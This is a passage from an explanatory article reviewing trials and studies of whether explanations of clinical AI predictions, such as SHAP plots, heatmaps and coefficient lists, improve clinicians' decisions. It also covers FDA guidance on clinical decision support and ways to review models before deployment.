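If a surgeon plans to order 2 units, the system recommends 4 and the surgeon settles on 3, the weight is 0.5, because the surgeon moved halfway to the recommendation. Among senior doctors, the average weight was 0.34 with the advice alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with SHAP and the interpretation. Among junior doctors, it was 0.51, 0.59 and 0.73. Trust and satisfaction rose in the same order.

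The written interpretation had a clear effect beyond that of the plot. This calls for care because the interpretation can misdescribe the explanation shown in the plot. A sentence such as "high lactate suggests poor circulation" may be medically sound even if lactate had little influence on the model's output. A high weight of advice is also desirable only if the advice is good.

### What happens when the model is wrong

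Suppose clinicians accept 80% of a model's correct predictions and 80% of its wrong ones, and adding explanations raises both figures to 90%. Clinicians now trust the model more, and if it is usually better than they are, their overall accuracy has also risen. But the explanations have not helped them tell correct predictions from wrong ones, and they now accept more of the wrong ones. To detect this, a study has to include some wrong predictions and report the acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions separately.

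In a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed AI predictions to clinicians in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reported that 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays.

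Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard prediction | +2.9 |
| Standard prediction with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 |
| Biased prediction with explanation | −9.1 |

The summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) concludes that explanations did not mitigate the harm from biased predictions. The small difference in favour of explanations could be due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. A useful effect remains possible, but it would not have made up for the whole drop caused by the biased predictions.

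The heatmaps did contain a warning, because they explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But the clinicians' accuracy did not recover. Jabbour said that researchers still need better tools for explaining a model's decisions in a way clinicians can understand. A list with the entry "age over 80" might be easier to interpret than a highlighted patch of bone, but the trial did not test lists.

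There is less evidence from tabular data. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) compared SHAP with a small decision tree as explanations for a model that recommended whether to hospitalize or discharge patients with COVID-19. Clinicians followed the recommendation 86% of the time. Orlowska's thesis on the same project reports that only half of the predictions they saw were correct. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. Only ten clinicians took part, and the 86% figure does not show how often they would have followed the same recommendations without an explanation.

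In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked as they received safe and unsafe AI advice with explanations. The doctors studied the explanations no more closely when the advice was unsafe, although one would expect them to if they were using the explanations to check the advice.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, explanations written by language models increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians resisted wrong advice better than other participants, and did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. People also relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. These explanations were fluent text,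 which may persuade in ways a list of numbers does not.

### Explanations of medical images

The most extensive evidence concerns images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The counts in the table include only studies that measured an outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect or negative |
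|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 5 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Protection against wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The encouraging count for diagnostic decisions includes studies that compared an explained prediction with no AI at all, so it may partly reflect the benefit of the predictions themselves. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the heatmap was added. The heatmap's 0.8 points were not statistically significant and amount to about seven more correct readings out of 875, if every surgeon read every scan. Because the heatmaps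 always came last, even this small gain might reflect a further look at the scan. When an explanation led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

Other careful studies in the review had similar results. Forty-five emergency doctors received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating real patients, and did not change their diagnoses. Twenty-eight clinicians assessing breast cancer were less accurate with more detailed explanations than with the simplest display. A separate experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions found that neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numbers reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. The review discusses this experiment but does not count it, because researchers had designed the explanations by hand.

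People can also misjudge how well they have understood an explanation. In a study of 27 eye doctors, participants often overrated their own comprehension, so high ratings from clinicians are weak evidence that they have drawn the right conclusions. Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and none measured whether patients did better.

### The case for showing explanations

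Some results favour explanations. In the JAMA trial, accuracy was slightly higher when a standard prediction came with an explanation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also found a benefit, in remote consultations. Clinicians in that study trusted the system slightly less when it showed each feature's contribution than when they saw the Centor score, a standard checklist (4.62 against 4.95). A tool can therefore improve decisions without increasing trust, and the reverse is also possible.

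Explanations may also help clinicians judge how sure they should be. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment in which explanations written by a language model made physicians' confidence better match whether they were right, but did not make them significantly more accurate. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, explanations did not significantly change trust, satisfaction or understanding. Clinicians rated the tool slightly more helpful for decisions they were less sure about, but this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

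The form of an explanation may matter more than whether one is given. Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistent benefits for explanations based on examples. In one study of 16 clinicians, showing similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, with ten clinicians, showing evidence both for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy and helped clinicians trust the system when trust was warranted. Both studies were small. A list of coefficients can also present both sides by showing which inputs raise the predicted risk and which lower it. The Danish psychologists whom Kelly and colleagues interviewed liked this format because it resembled their own reasoning, though they would rely on the tool only for low-risk tasks such as screening before an interview.

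Clinicians often say they want explanations so they can check a model. *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults*, a study of stroke rehabilitation, cites earlier work in which clinicians considered it critical that a model report its most influential features, because this let them compare the model's process with their own judgement.

Clinicians can reasonably use the explanation to decide how much weight to give a prediction they disagree with. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of death at 10%, the model predicts 30%, and the explanation lists lactate as the top factor. If the doctor knows that the patient had a seizure an hour ago, which can briefly raise lactate, they have a reason to discount the prediction. For another patient, the explanation might list a fall in urine output that the doctor had overlooked, and the doctor might then move towards the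 model's estimate. The 30% prediction alone would not help with either disagreement.

However, the comparison works only if the prediction really depends on the features in the list. If the prediction of 30% hardly depends on lactate, the doctor is discounting it for the wrong reason. Running the model again with a normal lactate value would show how much it depends on lactate. If the risk falls to 12%, the seizure explains most of the disagreement, but if it falls only to 28%, the seizure explains almost none of it.

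### What US regulators expect a clinician to be able to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from 29 January, explains which software falls outside these rules. One of the four legal conditions is that a health professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways, but it recommends giving the clinician:

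- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is meant for
- the inputs it needs, why they are relevant, how to obtain them and what quality they must have
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
- information about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values

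The guidance also says it helps to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails the condition partly because the clinician cannot see which key variables influenced the recommendations.

A list of coefficients could help fill that gap, but it covers only a small part of what the FDA recommends. It does not show whether the developers tested the model on similar patients, or whether the lactate value was measured or filled in. The guidance also does not prescribe a method of explanation or set a standard for faithfulness. A developer could therefore offer a plausible list of key variables that describes the model badly.

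Even an excellent explanation would probably not exempt a sepsis model from regulation. The FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation, so software for time-critical decisions does not meet the condition. It classes as devices both sepsis alerts and software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide an immediate escalation of care. It treats software more lightly when it estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant to help with planning.

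The reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The guidance distinguishes between following bad advice and failing to act because no alert appeared. An explanation attached to a prediction can at best help with the first, because if the model misses a patient and raises no alert, the doctor may never open the explanation.

### Using a list for one patient

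The evidence supports treating the list as a prompt to check the record and the model's output. It does not support using the list as a reason to believe the prediction. A doctor could use it in this order:

1. Estimate the patient's risk before looking at the prediction or the list. The *Nature Medicine* study suggests that this may reduce overreliance.
2. Check that the values behind the largest entries are real, recent and in the right units.
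3. Look for facts that the model does not have, such as a recent seizure, a drug that is holding up the blood pressure, or a patient's wish to refuse treatment.
4. If the model's estimate is still very different, change the disputed inputs to realistic alternatives and run the model again.

Even with good software for the last step, a busy doctor will not do this for every patient. It makes most sense when the doctor's estimate and the model's would lead to different treatments.

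The list also helps doctors avoid counting the same evidence twice. A doctor who sees a risk of 30% and a high lactate might raise the estimate further. If rerunning the model with normal lactate lowers the risk substantially, the 30% already includes the lactate result.

No entry on the list is a reason to start or stop a treatment. Clinicians need evidence about the treatment's effects to make that decision, as they would without the model.

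### Reviewing a model before deployment

People who review a model before a hospital adopts it can make better use of explanations because they have more time, can compare many patients, and can ask for changes before anyone is harmed. A negative coefficient for asthma looks like an oddity in one patient's list, but it is hard to miss when it appears for every patient with asthma. Plots of coefficients against laboratory values, like those for sepsis, can also show that a model treats high and low potassium alike.

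Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a separate term for some pairs of inputs, which made the asthma effect visible. Clinical experts could then correct that part of the model without changing the rest. They could not do the same with a neural network, because it has no separate part for asthma. Removing the asthma field and retraining the network may not help, because it could infer the condition from an inhaler prescription.

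Reviewers need clinical knowledge to recognise a problem of this kind, and they must ask how patients in the training data were treated. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) offers useful questions to go with the lists: which decision the tool changes, whether its developers studied similar patients, how they defined the outcome, and what happens when the model is wrong. The first question would have exposed the danger in the pneumonia model, because the model predicted who died after the usual treatment, but the hospitals wanted to use it to choose the treatment.

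A hospital can also test the explanations on its own staff. It could give clinicians a set of past cases that includes wrong predictions, show the explanations to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, and record how often each group accepts the right predictions and the wrong ones. If the explanations raise both rates equally, they persuade staff without helping them spot errors. The hospital might then show only the prediction on the ward and keep the explanations for those who audit the model.
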